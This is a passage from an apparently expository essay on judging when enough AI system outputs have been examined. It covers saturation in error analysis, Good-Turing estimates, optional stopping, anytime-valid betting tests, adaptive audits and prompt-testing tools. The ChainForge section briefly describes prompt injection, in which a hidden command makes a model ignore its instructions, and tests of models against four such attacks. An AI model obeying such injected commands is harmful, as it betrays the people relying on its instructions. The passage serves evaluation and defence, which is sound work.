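A footnote in one of Husain's earlier guides, quoted by Willison (2024), advises people to "keep reading logs until you feel like you aren't learning anything new". In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) now recommend reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing until new ones stop revealing types of failure or changing the existing types. They advise that a person annotate at least the first 30 without help, because an AI agent's early guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that take knowledge of the product to recognise. After that, an agent can search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

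They offer 100 traces as a "useful guardrail" without deriving the number. The discovery formula gives 100 random traces about a 95% chance of including any given failure that occurs in 3% of sessions. If there are ten such failures and they occur independently, the chance of catching all ten is about 61%.

In the second stage, an agent that looks for more examples of known failures will mostly find known failures, so new types may stop appearing because of how the agent searches. Husain and Shankar reduce this risk by having an agent pick a varied set of traces at the start, much as Glaser and Strauss wanted. Reading some randomly chosen traces at the end, without suggestions, would be a better check on whether the list is complete.

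Researchers who study AI agents also claim saturation. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) examined 150 cases in which coding agents had failed to fix a software fault. After refining an initial list of failure types, the researchers needed no new categories to cover the full set, which they took as a sign of saturation. If all 150 had been fresh random cases, the rule of three would put the share of failures that fit none of the types below about 2%. That would be a good result for those agents on those tasks, provided the categories were narrow enough that a new kind of failure would not have fit them.

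### How much is still unseen?

A reader who has seen the same few mistakes for an hour can do better than rely on a feeling. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, asked how likely it is that the next animal caught in a survey will belong to a species that nobody has caught yet. His answer, which he credits to Alan Turing, needs only two numbers:

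chance that the next example is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / n

Here n is the number of examples so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives a simple justification. If one example is set aside, it counts as a surprise when its kind doesn't appear among the others, which happens only when that kind appears once in the whole sample. Setting aside each example in turn therefore gives n₁ surprises in n tries.

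Suppose the shop's staff read 50 randomly chosen conversations and give each a single label, using the first failure if there are several.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No failure | 38 |
| Quoted last year's returns policy | 5 |
| Invented a delivery date | 3 |
| Answered in the wrong language | 1 |
| Promised a refund that the shop doesn't offer | 1 |
| Ignored a request to speak to a person | 1 |
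| Mixed up two orders | 1 |

Four kinds of failure appear only once, so the chance that the next conversation will contain a new kind is about 4/50, or 8%. With 2,000 questions a month, that would be about 160 answers that go wrong in ways the staff haven't seen. The observed rate for all failures in the same table is 12/50, or 24%. The ratio of the two, 4/12, suggests that about a third of future failures will be of an unfamiliar kind.

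Suppose the last new type turned up in the 38th conversation, and the staff have since read twelve in a row without finding another. If each conversation has an 8% chance of showing something new, twelve in a row will show nothing new 37% of the time. Most people would still feel that they had reached saturation after such a run.

The 8% is a rough estimate. Another fifty conversations could easily have contained two one-off failures or seven, which would give 4% or 14%. Good says that his results apply better the larger n₁ is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a mathematical guarantee from earlier work that holds for any mix of kinds, but it is too loose to help here. At 95% confidence, it allows the estimate to be wrong by 74 percentage points with 50 examples, and by 7 with 5,000. The actual error will usually be much smaller. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is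 zero, but this doesn't prove that there are no unseen kinds left.

The method also needs a random sample. If an agent has picked out unusual traces, one-off failures will be more common in the sample than in ordinary use, and the estimate will be too high. If it has searched for familiar failures, the estimate will probably be too low.

Even so, counting the problems that affect only one user can show that more remain to be found than a smooth curve predicts. In Nielsen and Landauer's study of the office programs, 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user each. On average, each user revealed about five problems that none of the others did, so a sixteenth would probably have revealed about five more. The fitted curve, which treats all problems as equally easy to find, predicts fewer than three. Nielsen and Landauer noticed the 76 problems and concluded that 15 users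 may not have been enough for such a large product.

### Failures that the reader misses

Readers can only list a failure if it occurs in the conversations they read and they notice it. If a type of failure occurs in 5% of conversations, there is a 92% chance that a set of 50 will contain it. If the reader recognises it only 40% of the time, the chance that it gets listed falls to 64%. A reader who doesn't know the returns policy may never notice when the system misstates it, and will reach saturation sooner than a colleague who does.

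This happened in Nielsen and Landauer's data. Three groups inspected the same telephone banking system, which had 16 known problems. On average, a person without usability training found 22% of them, a usability specialist 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of system 60%. The curve fitted to the untrained group's results levelled off at 12 problems. More untrained inspectors would have made that total look more certain without revealing the problems they were overlooking.

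Software can also stop too early. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system of language models that labels the records of AI agents at work, groups the labels into categories, and stops when two rounds in a row add fewer new categories than a set threshold. On three benchmarks, they compared its categories with failure types that human experts had drawn up from the same records. The system covered 91% of the experts' types on one benchmark but only about 75% on the other two. It also found failures that the experts' lists lacked, so neither list was complete. It is therefore useful to have a second reader make a separate list, and to check whether the two lists differ before merging them.

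### Categories that are too broad

The staff could also reach saturation by relabelling. If they put the table's four one-off failures under "wrong or unhelpful answer", no kind of failure would appear exactly once and the Good-Turing estimate would fall from 8% to zero, although the assistant would be no better. Saunders and colleagues argue more generally that saturation follows directly from how researchers code their data, so it can't show that they coded it well.

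Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much the breadth of the categories matters. They collected 3,211 failed discussions in which several language models had tried to agree on an answer, and sorted the failures into a few broad types and 26 narrow ones. Fifty discussions were enough to reveal all the broad types but only 81% of the narrow ones. Finding 92% of the narrow types took 200 discussions, 95% took 500 and 99% took 2,000. All of these discussions had failed, but a product team also sees many successes. At the 13% failure rate from the earlier example, the shop would have to read about 385 conversations to find 50 failures.

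Very narrow categories cause the opposite problem, because every failure is unique if described in enough detail. A sensible test is whether two failures need the same fix. Lu and colleagues found that the experts' label "inefficient plan" included a shopping agent that kept switching between turning pages and restarting its search without using what it had found. That failure needs a different fix from other kinds of inefficiency, so it belongs in its own category. Wrong answers about returns and delivery can share a category if they come from the same outdated document, though the staff may have to look at several examples to find out.

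### New models and rare disasters

Saturation applies only to the system that produced the logs. When the supplier replaces the model, the old list of failures is still worth checking, but the new model may fail in ways that aren't on it. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis after a change of model, a new feature or an edited prompt, with at least 100 fresh traces each time. Between these reviews, it suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones such as very long conversations. Fifteen random traces have a 26% chance of including a new failure that occurs in 2% of sessions. Choosing unusual traces improves the odds if the failure makes customers argue or try again, but not if they believe the wrong answer and leave.

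The rule is least useful for failures that are both rare and serious. It gives every kind of failure the same weight, so an answer in the wrong language counts as much as a leaked home address. If the assistant leaks an address in one conversation in a thousand, a team that stops after 100 conversations has a 90% chance of not having seen a leak. Serious problems don't reliably show up first, either. Perfetti's testers met many serious obstacles for the first time with their later users, although Nielsen and Landauer cite work by Virzi in which severe usability problems were much easier to find than minor ones. A team worried about leaks should try to cause one, by asking for other customers' details in every way it can think of, even if the logs have shown nothing new for weeks.

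## Statistical rules for stopping early

Saturation is a rule for ending a search for kinds of failure. Someone who wants to know how often a system fails, or which of two prompts is better, usually watches the score and stops when the answer seems clear. Statisticians call this optional stopping. Stopping early can save a great deal of work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies Bayesian optimal stopping to the problem, calculates that a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each, run five times, takes a million calls for a single model. But ordinary margins of error and significance tests assume that the tester fixed the sample size beforehand, and they can be badly wrong if it depended on the results.

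### A race between two equal prompts

Suppose the shop has two equally good prompts for its assistant, A and B. The manager gives both the same customer question, picks the better answer, and repeats this with new questions until one prompt is three wins ahead. There are no ties, so each prompt has a 50% chance of winning each comparison.

After the first comparison, one prompt leads by one. The next two comparisons have a one-in-four chance of extending that lead to three. Otherwise, one prompt is again ahead by one, and the next two comparisons have the same chance of producing a lead of three. A "winner" is therefore certain to emerge eventually. This takes four such pairs on average, or nine comparisons including the first.

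If a manager compares two equally good prompts until one leads by three wins, one will eventually reach that lead by chance, after nine comparisons on average. The winner will by then have won an average of 76% of the comparisons, which looks convincing. If the manager had fixed the number at nine beforehand, a split of 6–3 or wider would have occurred about half the time. Requiring a larger lead only delays the result. A lead of five is just as certain to appear, but takes 25 comparisons on average.

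The race is still a reasonable way to pick a prompt. If A gives the better answer to 60% of questions, A wins the race 77% of the time, and if the prompts are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the manager picks. But a win for A doesn't show that A is better, because one prompt would have won even if the two were equally good.

### Looking at results as they arrive

Significance tests have the same weakness. A test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the tester hopes to refute, such as "A and B are equally good". The tester rejects this claim if the results would be surprising in a world where it was true. The error rate, α (alpha), is the chance of a false alarm, which means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. It is usually set at 5%, but that figure assumes the tester looks at the results only once. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five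 evenly spaced looks and about 19% with ten, and a false alarm is certain if the tester can keep looking forever.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people choose between two described options. The simulated choices were coin tosses, so any effect a test found was a false positive. Tests were run after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while a version designed for repeated looks kept the false positive rate below 5%.

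Statisticians have complained since at least the 1940s about researchers who keep checking their data and stop once the result is significant. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite Anscombe's 1954 name for this, "sampling to a foregone conclusion", and a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. A psychologist who led a famous study of "power posing", and later disowned its conclusion, described running about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, which she wrote had "seemed like saving money" at the time.

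Evidence is mixed on whether companies stop experiments when the results look favourable. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, studied 2,101 commercial experiments that compared versions of something, such as a web page, on a company's own users. The experimenters could check the results every day, and about 73% stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Berman and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of false discoveries from 33% to 40%. Most of the false discoveries would have occurred without this practice, because about three quarters of the changes had no effect. By contrast, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* found essentially no sign of it in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms. Neither study covers AI evaluation.

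### Betting against a claim

*Always Valid Inference* (2015) proposes changing the statistics to suit people who want to watch their tests as they run. One way to do this is to measure evidence as the winnings from imaginary bets.

Suppose the manager wants to refute the claim that the assistant fails on 20% of questions or more. The manager starts with an imaginary £1 and bets all of it on each new question, drawn at random from the customer emails. A good answer multiplies the money by 1.1875, and a failure multiplies it by 0.25. If the assistant fails on exactly 20% of questions, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is:

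0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1

If it fails more often than that, the manager loses money on average. (The multipliers come from comparing two failure rates. A good answer is 0.95/0.80 times as likely at a 5% failure rate as at a 20% one, and a failure is 0.05/0.20 times as likely.)

| Questions so far | What happened | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | £1.00 |
| 10 | Ten good answers | £5.58 |
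| 11 | One failure | £1.39 |
| 27 | Sixteen more good answers | £21.80 |

The manager can stop and reject the claim as soon as the money reaches £20. The chance of rejecting a true claim this way is at most 5%, even if the manager checks the money after every question. Suppose 1,000 managers each start with £1, test an assistant that really does fail on 20% of questions, and stop if they reach £20. The bets are fair, so however long they play, the group's total will still average £1,000. Nobody can have less than nothing, so on average no more than 50 of them can reach £20.

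If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α times the original stake is at most α. Statisticians call a running total with this kind of guarantee an e-process, and methods built on it "anytime-valid".

Being free to stop early means the manager needs more good answers. With no failures, the manager reaches £20 on the eighteenth question, whereas a test whose length is fixed in advance needs only 14 good answers to reject the same claim. Each failure means the manager needs about eight more good answers.

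The same method shows that the race between the two prompts proved little. Suppose the manager puts 50p on A and 50p on B, and bets a fifth of each pot on every comparison, so that a win multiplies that pot by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. When A leads 6–3, the manager has 99p in total, slightly less than the original £1.

Deciding how much money is enough takes some judgement. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 "might merit attention" and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. By that standard, the manager's original ten good answers merited attention. In a later article for a general readership, Shafer adds that the amount needed depends partly on who is betting, since careful bets based on expertise are more persuasive than careless ones. The tester must also place each bet before seeing the outcome.

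In *There are natural scores*, Greenland (2021) objects that countless betting scores are mathematically possible, so researchers need to justify their choice by the goals of their study. The choice doesn't affect the 5% guarantee, but it can make a test very slow. The manager's bet suits an assistant that fails on 5% of questions, and such an assistant will reach £20 after about 33 questions on average. An assistant that fails on 10% also deserves to pass, but it will need about 190 questions with the same bet.

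A tester can run such a bet against every possible failure rate at once and keep the rates not yet refuted. The result is a confidence sequence, a range that is recalculated after each question and has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every step. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) built such ranges for benchmark scores and tried to shrink them faster by letting software choose the most informative questions, but choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better.

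Some statisticians argue that a Bayesian doesn't need special rules for stopping early. After ten good answers, the manager with a uniform prior put the chance of a failure rate above 5% at 57%, and that figure is the same whether the manager planned to stop at ten or decided to stop after seeing the results. Ramdas and colleagues accept this argument when the prior states what the tester believed before seeing any data. However, people often use a standard prior for convenience, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports that Bayesian conclusions are then unaffected by the stopping rule only under specific conditions.

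### Six reasons to stop a benchmark

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies an older method from clinical trials, the group sequential test, to AI benchmarks. The tester decides beforehand how many times to look at the results and uses a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would need. With five planned looks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The tester can stop at any planned look, but the guarantee doesn't cover looks added after the planned ones, which the bets would allow.

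Arviv and colleagues list six conditions for stopping. The examples from the shop show how different they are.

| Stopping rule | The tester stops when | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The difference between two systems is statistically significant | Assistant A is better than B |
| Equivalence | The difference is within a margin too small to matter | A and B are within 2 points, so the manager buys the cheaper one |
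| Precision | The range around a score is narrow enough | The manager knows the failure rate to within 3 points either way |
| Threshold crossing | The score is clearly above or below a limit | The failure rate is clearly below 5% |
| Futility | A useful difference has become unlikely | B is very unlikely to turn out 2 points better than A |
| Diminishing returns | More examples would add little precision | Another batch of questions would hardly narrow the range |

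Users can easily declare two assistants equivalent too early. A tie after twenty questions doesn't meet the condition, because the range around the difference is still far wider than 2 points.

Stopping at diminishing returns differs from the other rules because it doesn't depend on what the tester needs to know. If the assistant fails on 13% of questions, then after 200 questions the margin of error is nearly 5 percentage points either way, and ten more questions would narrow it by about a tenth of a point. A manager who stopped at that point would avoid some tedious work but still couldn't tell whether the failure rate was 9% or 17%.

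To measure the savings, Arviv and colleagues took the recorded answers of 206 models that interpret images and replayed them as if each evaluation were happening live. The full benchmark had about 14,400 examples. Estimating a model's score to within 3 points either way took about 15% of the examples, while estimating it to within 2 points took about 30%, and to within 1.5 points about half. Stopping at diminishing returns saved 44% of the examples and reduced precision by 0.13 points. The common shortcut of running 1,000 examples or fewer often left a margin of more than 5.5 points.

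Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the sequential test usually saved at least 60% of the examples. It separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. The sequential test did better because it used fewer examples on easy pairs and more on close ones, where it could use the whole benchmark, twelve times as many examples as the fixed sample. They note that the fixed test is more powerful at a given sample size.

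In one simulation, a product team would replace its model only for a gain of at least 2 points, and the method used 63% of the examples on average. In another, the team dropped any model clearly below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. This took 30% of the examples, compared with 50% without the cut-off.

These figures describe how much testing was needed. Arviv and colleagues didn't report how often an early verdict was wrong, for example by checking it against the full benchmark. The 5% error rate is a theoretical result that depends on several assumptions, including that the examples are independent. It also applies to each comparison separately, and they didn't correct for comparing many pairs. A team that runs 20 comparisons between equally good models should therefore expect about one false winner.

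### Searching for a weak spot

Testers looking for faults often concentrate on a suspected weak point, such as disputed charges. Their results can't give an overall failure rate, but *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can still support a different claim.

Their auditor, a person or a program, searches for a failure mode, which they define as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of the input population and on which the system scores below a set limit. For the shop, a failure mode might be any kind of question that makes up at least 5% of the total and that the assistant answers correctly less than 85% of the time. In the earlier example, the assistant gets 87% of all questions right but only 60% of those about disputed charges, so an overall score would hide the problem.

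Under the null hypothesis, the system has no failure mode, so every large enough group meets the limit. A bet that the system will fail is then at best fair, whichever group the auditor picks next. The auditor can therefore follow hunches, change direction and stop at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

Suppose the manager bets that a group's accuracy is 60% rather than 85%. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and each good answer by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7. Five failures in ten questions about disputed charges turn £1 into about £24, which is enough to conclude that the assistant has a weak spot. The manager can choose the group freely but must draw each question from it at random, because picking out the hardest dispute would make the bet unfair.

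Passing an audit is harder to define, because an auditor who has found nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues therefore add an opposing null hypothesis, that this auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m attempts. Refuting it means the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully refute it before attempt m, since the auditor could always find the weak spot on the next try. An audit can find a failure in ten questions, but a pass takes more than m. With a budget of 40 and a bet that accuracy is 95% rather than 85%, the assistant would need 27 good answers in a row to pass, starting with the fortieth.

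This method comes closest to the way ordinary people test in its choice of budget, m. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, to make a typical user unlikely to meet a failure mode, m can be the number of test cases such a user would try. They recommend a larger budget when failures are dangerous or rare. Nobody seems to have measured how many cases a typical user would try. A budget set this way also protects only one user at a time. If the shop has a thousand customers and each tries ten questions, together they will explore far more of the system's behaviour than any one of them.

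Zhou and colleagues tested the method in two main experiments. In the first, they simulated a model's right and wrong answers to 448 graduate-level science questions, varying how weak it was at chemistry. An auditing program that learned from each result found the weakness more often than plans fixed in advance. An auditor told where to look could find it in 15 to 25 questions. When there was no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

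The fixed plans often passed systems that had a real failure mode. These passes were correct by the definition, since those auditors hadn't found one, but a customer who read "passed the audit" would probably think the system was sound. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass does come to mean that the system is sound as the budget grows, provided the auditor can eventually home in on any failure mode that exists. A real audit has a limited budget, and its auditor may not be that good.

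The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The auditing program learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the best version of the test found a failure mode more often than all the others except an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance. The search was fairly easy, though, because 11 of the 28 categories fell below the limit when it was set at 83%, so an auditor choosing at random would have picked one of them about 40% of the time.

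### What the tester still has to choose

The guarantees cover errors due to chance and to looking at the results early, but not errors from asking the wrong questions or marking the answers incorrectly.

Like the rule of three, the bets can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. If the manager tests only easy questions, the money will reach £20 after about 20 of them, however badly the assistant handles disputed charges. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that when auditors write or generate their own test cases, the audit describes that mix of inputs, which may differ from what real users send.

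Scoring matters just as much. Suppose the manager has a language model mark the answers and it misses half of the failures. An assistant that fails on 20% of questions then appears to fail on 10%. The bets described above are then certain to reach £20 eventually, after about 190 questions on average, and the manager will reject a true claim. Asking more questions only makes the wrong verdict more likely. Arviv and colleagues used a small language model to score the recorded answers, so their statistical guarantee applies to that model's marks.

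The tester also chooses the limits, and stricter ones take more work. Ruling out a 5% failure rate instead of 20% takes at least 73 good answers if the manager bets on a true rate of 1%. Reducing the chance of a false pass from 5% to 1% means waiting for £100 instead of £20, which raises the run of good answers needed in the original example from 18 to 27. The tester should decide whether the extra work is worthwhile based on the stakes, as the manager did when considering ten more questions. The conventional 5% is the same whatever the stakes. In the clinical-notes experiment, no category would have been below the limit if it had been 55% instead of 83%.

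The freedom to stop a test early does not include the freedom to start again. If a manager loses most of the £1, rewrites the prompt and begins with a new £1, the problem is the same as in prompt-hacking, because each new test is another chance to pass by luck. Counting all the stakes solves this, since a manager who has put in £14 and ends up with £20 has won very little.

Neither team tested its method with users. Arviv and colleagues replayed recorded answers. Zhou and colleagues used an automated auditor and left collaboration between people and AI agents to future work. So we don't know whether people would set sensible limits, understand what a pass means, or keep to the rule when ten good answers in a row made it seem unnecessary.

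The nearest evidence from users comes from an experiment with charts. *Studying Early Decision Making with Progressive Bar Charts* (Patil, Richer and colleagues, 2023) asked people to compare averages while the data was still loading and the bars changed every second. Participants were right 92% of the time after seeing only 18% of the data. Adding confidence intervals or a faint trail of each bar's recent values didn't change this overall result, although participants' comments favoured the designs with a trail. People can evidently stop early and do well when a computer draws the sample and calculates the averages for them. Someone testing a chatbot has to choose the inputs, judge each output and keep count, none of which the experiment involved.

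## Interfaces that widen the sample

Several research tools automate part of prompt testing. Some send many inputs to a model at once, or grade the outputs automatically, so that users can review more of them. Others generate test inputs that users wouldn't have thought of, usually hard ones.

### Many prompts at once

*ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents a free visual tool for trying prompts on many inputs and models. The user writes a prompt with gaps, lists the texts to fill each gap, and picks the models and the number of responses to each prompt. The tool then sends every combination and shows the responses side by side. The user can also add a rule that scores the responses and plot the scores.

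The manager could put 50 customer emails into one gap and two versions of the assistant's instructions into another, then choose two models. One click would produce 50 × 2 × 2 = 200 answers. At half a minute each, they would take an hour and forty minutes to read.

A large number of outputs can come from very few different inputs. In the main example in *ChainForge*, a developer worries about prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a text to make the model ignore its instructions. The developer combines three writing commands with four attacks to make 12 prompts, then sends each prompt to four models three times, for a total of 144 outputs. After fifteen minutes, GPT-4 seems the most robust, with GPT-3.5 close behind, and the team picks GPT-3.5 because it is cheaper.

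Each model has produced 36 outputs, but in response to only four attacks. If a model resisted every time and the 36 outputs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 8%. If a model either always resists a given attack or always fails, there are only four independent examples and the bound is 53%. Even this bound assumes the four attacks are a random sample of those real users would try. The team plans to vary the commands next, which may improve the prompt but adds no new attacks.

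### From exploring to testing

Arawjo and colleagues watched 21 people use the tool for 75 minutes each, and interviewed eight others who had found it online and already used it or its code. In the lab, participants first chose a model for making emails sound more professional. They all saw the same outputs for four emails and had the same two written criteria, but eight chose PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. One participant praised PaLM 2 for its long emails, and another rejected it because they were too long. More examples wouldn't have settled that disagreement, because the two preferred different lengths.

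Participants then investigated a question of their own. Arawjo and colleagues describe three ways of working, which people tended to go through in order:

- In opportunistic exploration, they send a few prompts, read the results and change whatever seems interesting.
- In limited evaluation, they have had enough of reading and set up a rough automatic score.
- In iterative refinement, the prompts, inputs and scoring have mostly settled, and they make small changes and measure the effect.

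About half of the lab participants never moved beyond exploration. Some of the others set up the tools for a large test but hardly used them. One, who rated themselves an expert programmer and had done research on image models, set up a template, a scoring rule and a plot, then sent a single prompt to several models. More time might have helped, but Arawjo and colleagues also suspect that some people had trouble imagining how to make their tests more systematic.

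Having inputs to hand seems to have helped. A few lab participants brought a spreadsheet or a prompt they were already working on, and they set up an evaluation straight away. All six interviewees who used the interface had also imported data, and most had moved on to the second or third way of working. But they had also sought out the tool and liked it enough to keep it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of motivation. Still, it suggests that the manager's folder of emails could matter more than the choice of software.

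Five interviewees were using the tool to set up data processing, such as cleaning a column in a spreadsheet. A user who tests a prompt on every row of the spreadsheet has covered the whole input population, and has to generalise only if the prompt will also be used on other data, such as next month's spreadsheet.

### Letting software grade the outputs

A user with 200 outputs can ask a second language model to judge them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) conducted eight interviews and then built *EvalLM*, an interface where users describe in ordinary language what they want from an output. A language model then applies those criteria to the outputs of competing prompts. The model can judge far more outputs than a person would read, but the user then has to know whether it judges them well.

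Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, point out that most such tools leave users to trust the judge or check its verdicts by hand. Of the prompt tools they reviewed, only *EvalLM* offered a way to calculate how well the judge agreed with the user, and its user study left that feature out. Their own tool, EvalGen, is built around the comparison:

1. The user writes criteria, asks a language model to suggest some, or starts by grading at least five outputs.
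2. For each criterion, a language model writes several candidate checks. Some are short programs and others are instructions for a language-model judge.
3. Meanwhile the user grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and ends by pressing a button labelled "I'm Tired".
4. The tool keeps the checks that agree best with those grades and shows a report card of the agreement.

Two numbers on the report card matter most. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. If the true failure rate is p, the checks will flag this share of all outputs:

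p × coverage + (1 − p) × false failure rate

Suppose the shop's assistant fails on 10% of questions, and the checks flag 80% of bad answers (their coverage) and 10% of good answers (their false failure rate). The checks will flag 17% of all answers (8% bad and 9% good), so more than half of the flagged answers will be good. A manager who knew the coverage and false failure rate exactly could work backwards from 17% to the true failure rate of 10%.

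A few grades can't establish how good the checks are. If the manager grades fifty answers, about five will be bad. If the checks catch four of those five, the Wilson interval for their coverage runs from 38% to 96%. The report card is also likely to overstate how good the checks are, because the tool chose them for agreeing with the same grades. If twenty candidate checks pass or fail answers at random, the chance that at least one matches all of five grades is 47%. Real candidates aren't random, but the manager would still need to grade some new answers to find out how good the chosen ones are.

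Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that only grading every output would fully align the checks with the user, and that this would defeat the checks' purpose. Their "I'm Tired" button lets users stop grading when they are tired, as many people probably do anyway. Other tools also let users decide when they have seen enough. *CoPrompter* (2024) has users choose how many responses to evaluate, and *EvalAssist* (2025) lets them try out criteria on test cases and move to larger data sets once they are satisfied.

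### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen to nine practitioners who used language models in real products. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Even those who had graded some outputs first kept refining their standards as they saw more, and some changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

When a user's grading standard drifts, the sample is smaller than it looks. Suppose the manager grades 40 answers and decides halfway through that an answer fails if it doesn't link to the returns form. Two of the first 20 fail under the old standard, and six of the last 20 fail under the new one. The overall figure of 20% isn't the failure rate under either standard. Anyone who looked at the grades in order would also think the assistant was getting worse.

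Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely settle their criteria before judging some outputs, which is a strong conclusion to draw from nine participants. The researchers also supplied the task, because participants' own data might have been confidential, so participants may have started with vaguer standards than they would have had for their own products. People can also set some criteria without seeing any outputs. The manager, for example, knows in advance that quoting last year's returns policy is wrong.

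*MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people struggle to state their criteria and that these change over time. A sensible response is to revise the criteria while reading a first batch of answers, then keep them fixed while grading a second batch of new answers, and to estimate the failure rate from the second batch alone.

### Asking a language model for test cases

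Bulk senders and automatic judges don't help users who can't think what to test. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with AdaTest++, a tool for auditing, which here means searching a model for harmful or mistaken behaviour. The user asks a language model in plain words for test inputs, such as sentences about a person's criminal history that explain a situation. The tool runs these inputs through the model under audit, and the user marks each result as a pass, a fail or "not sure" and files it under a topic. The tool's templates for these requests draw on the strategies of six experts in algorithmic harm.

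Six practitioners from a large technology company then used the tool for half an hour each. Three looked for bias in a commercial program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. They saved about 50 tests each on average, and roughly half of these were failures. The tool's language model had written the inputs for 80% of the failures in the first task and 64% in the second. One participant found that the labelling program rated "He was born into a wealthy family" as positive and the same sentence about a poor family as negative.

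The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this was due to the tool. The participants found 0.83 failures a minute. Earlier users of the original AdaTest found between 0.6 and 2 a minute, on simpler tasks.

The study reveals more about how people interpret the tests they run. One participant trying to confirm that the bot couldn't do simple arithmetic kept adding operations such as "+ 5" to the same sum until it got one wrong. This proves the bot can fail, but almost any bot would fail if the tester kept going until it did. Two participants collecting arithmetic mistakes didn't save the sums that the bot got right. Another, looking for bias against Mormons, asked only for sentences that showed such bias, so they had no neutral sentences about Mormons for comparison.

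Rastogi and colleagues observed that participants had trouble deciding when they had confirmed a suspicion and should move on. This is one of the few direct observations of people struggling to judge whether they have seen enough of an AI system's behaviour, though it comes from six people and is not quantified. AdaTest++ gave participants more tests but did not help them match their confidence to the evidence or look for counter-evidence, which Rastogi and colleagues recommend that future tools do.

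### Cases meant to provoke

Botender, which Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026), in *Botender*, built for online communities on the chat platform Discord, doesn't wait for the user to ask for test cases. A member proposes a task for the community's bot by writing when it should act and what it should do. The tool then shows five invented situations, each with a message and the bot's actual reply. It looks for three common weaknesses in the instructions:

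- words that people could interpret differently, such as "inappropriate language";
- wording that is too narrow, such as a list of banned words that misses similar ones;
- possible harm to the community, such as a bot that enforces rules so strictly that newcomers leave.

For each weakness, one language-model step finds a doubtful phrase, another writes a message meant to expose the weakness, and a third checks whether the bot's reply exposes it. Members vote on whether each reply is good. They must vote on at least one case before saving a change, and a change needs three votes in favour to go live.

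To evaluate the generated cases, Kuo and colleagues recruited 90 people online and gave each of them one of nine sets of bot instructions. Each person reviewed five of these provocations and five ordinary test cases, in random order. They rated how far each case revealed ways to improve the instructions, giving the provocations an average of 4.1 and the ordinary cases 3.5. They also rated whether people might disagree about the reply, and the averages were 3.9 for the provocations and 3.2 for the ordinary cases. Most said the provocations revealed more problems than the ordinary cases.

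One reviewer commented that an ordinary set "shows the bot doing its job correctly". Such cases are dull for somebody revising the instructions, but they are at least as relevant as the difficult ones for somebody deciding whether to switch the bot on, because most real messages are ordinary. The reviewers were asked about problems, so their ratings don't show which set gives the more accurate impression of the bot.

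In a second study, 31 people in six Discord communities used Botender for five days. They created 137 proposals, saved 800 cases and deployed 69 tasks. Botender generated 95% of the saved cases. Participants said that 59% of their edits responded to particular cases and 37% to general issues. The cases also affected decisions, as when one group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting bot" after reading its replies. Afterwards, 30 of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender.

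That is only about six saved cases per proposal, though users may have read others without saving them. Kuo and colleagues could also have used the five days to count how often the finished bots misbehaved in real conversations, but they report only what participants did and thought. The study had no comparison group without the provocations.

### Growing a test set

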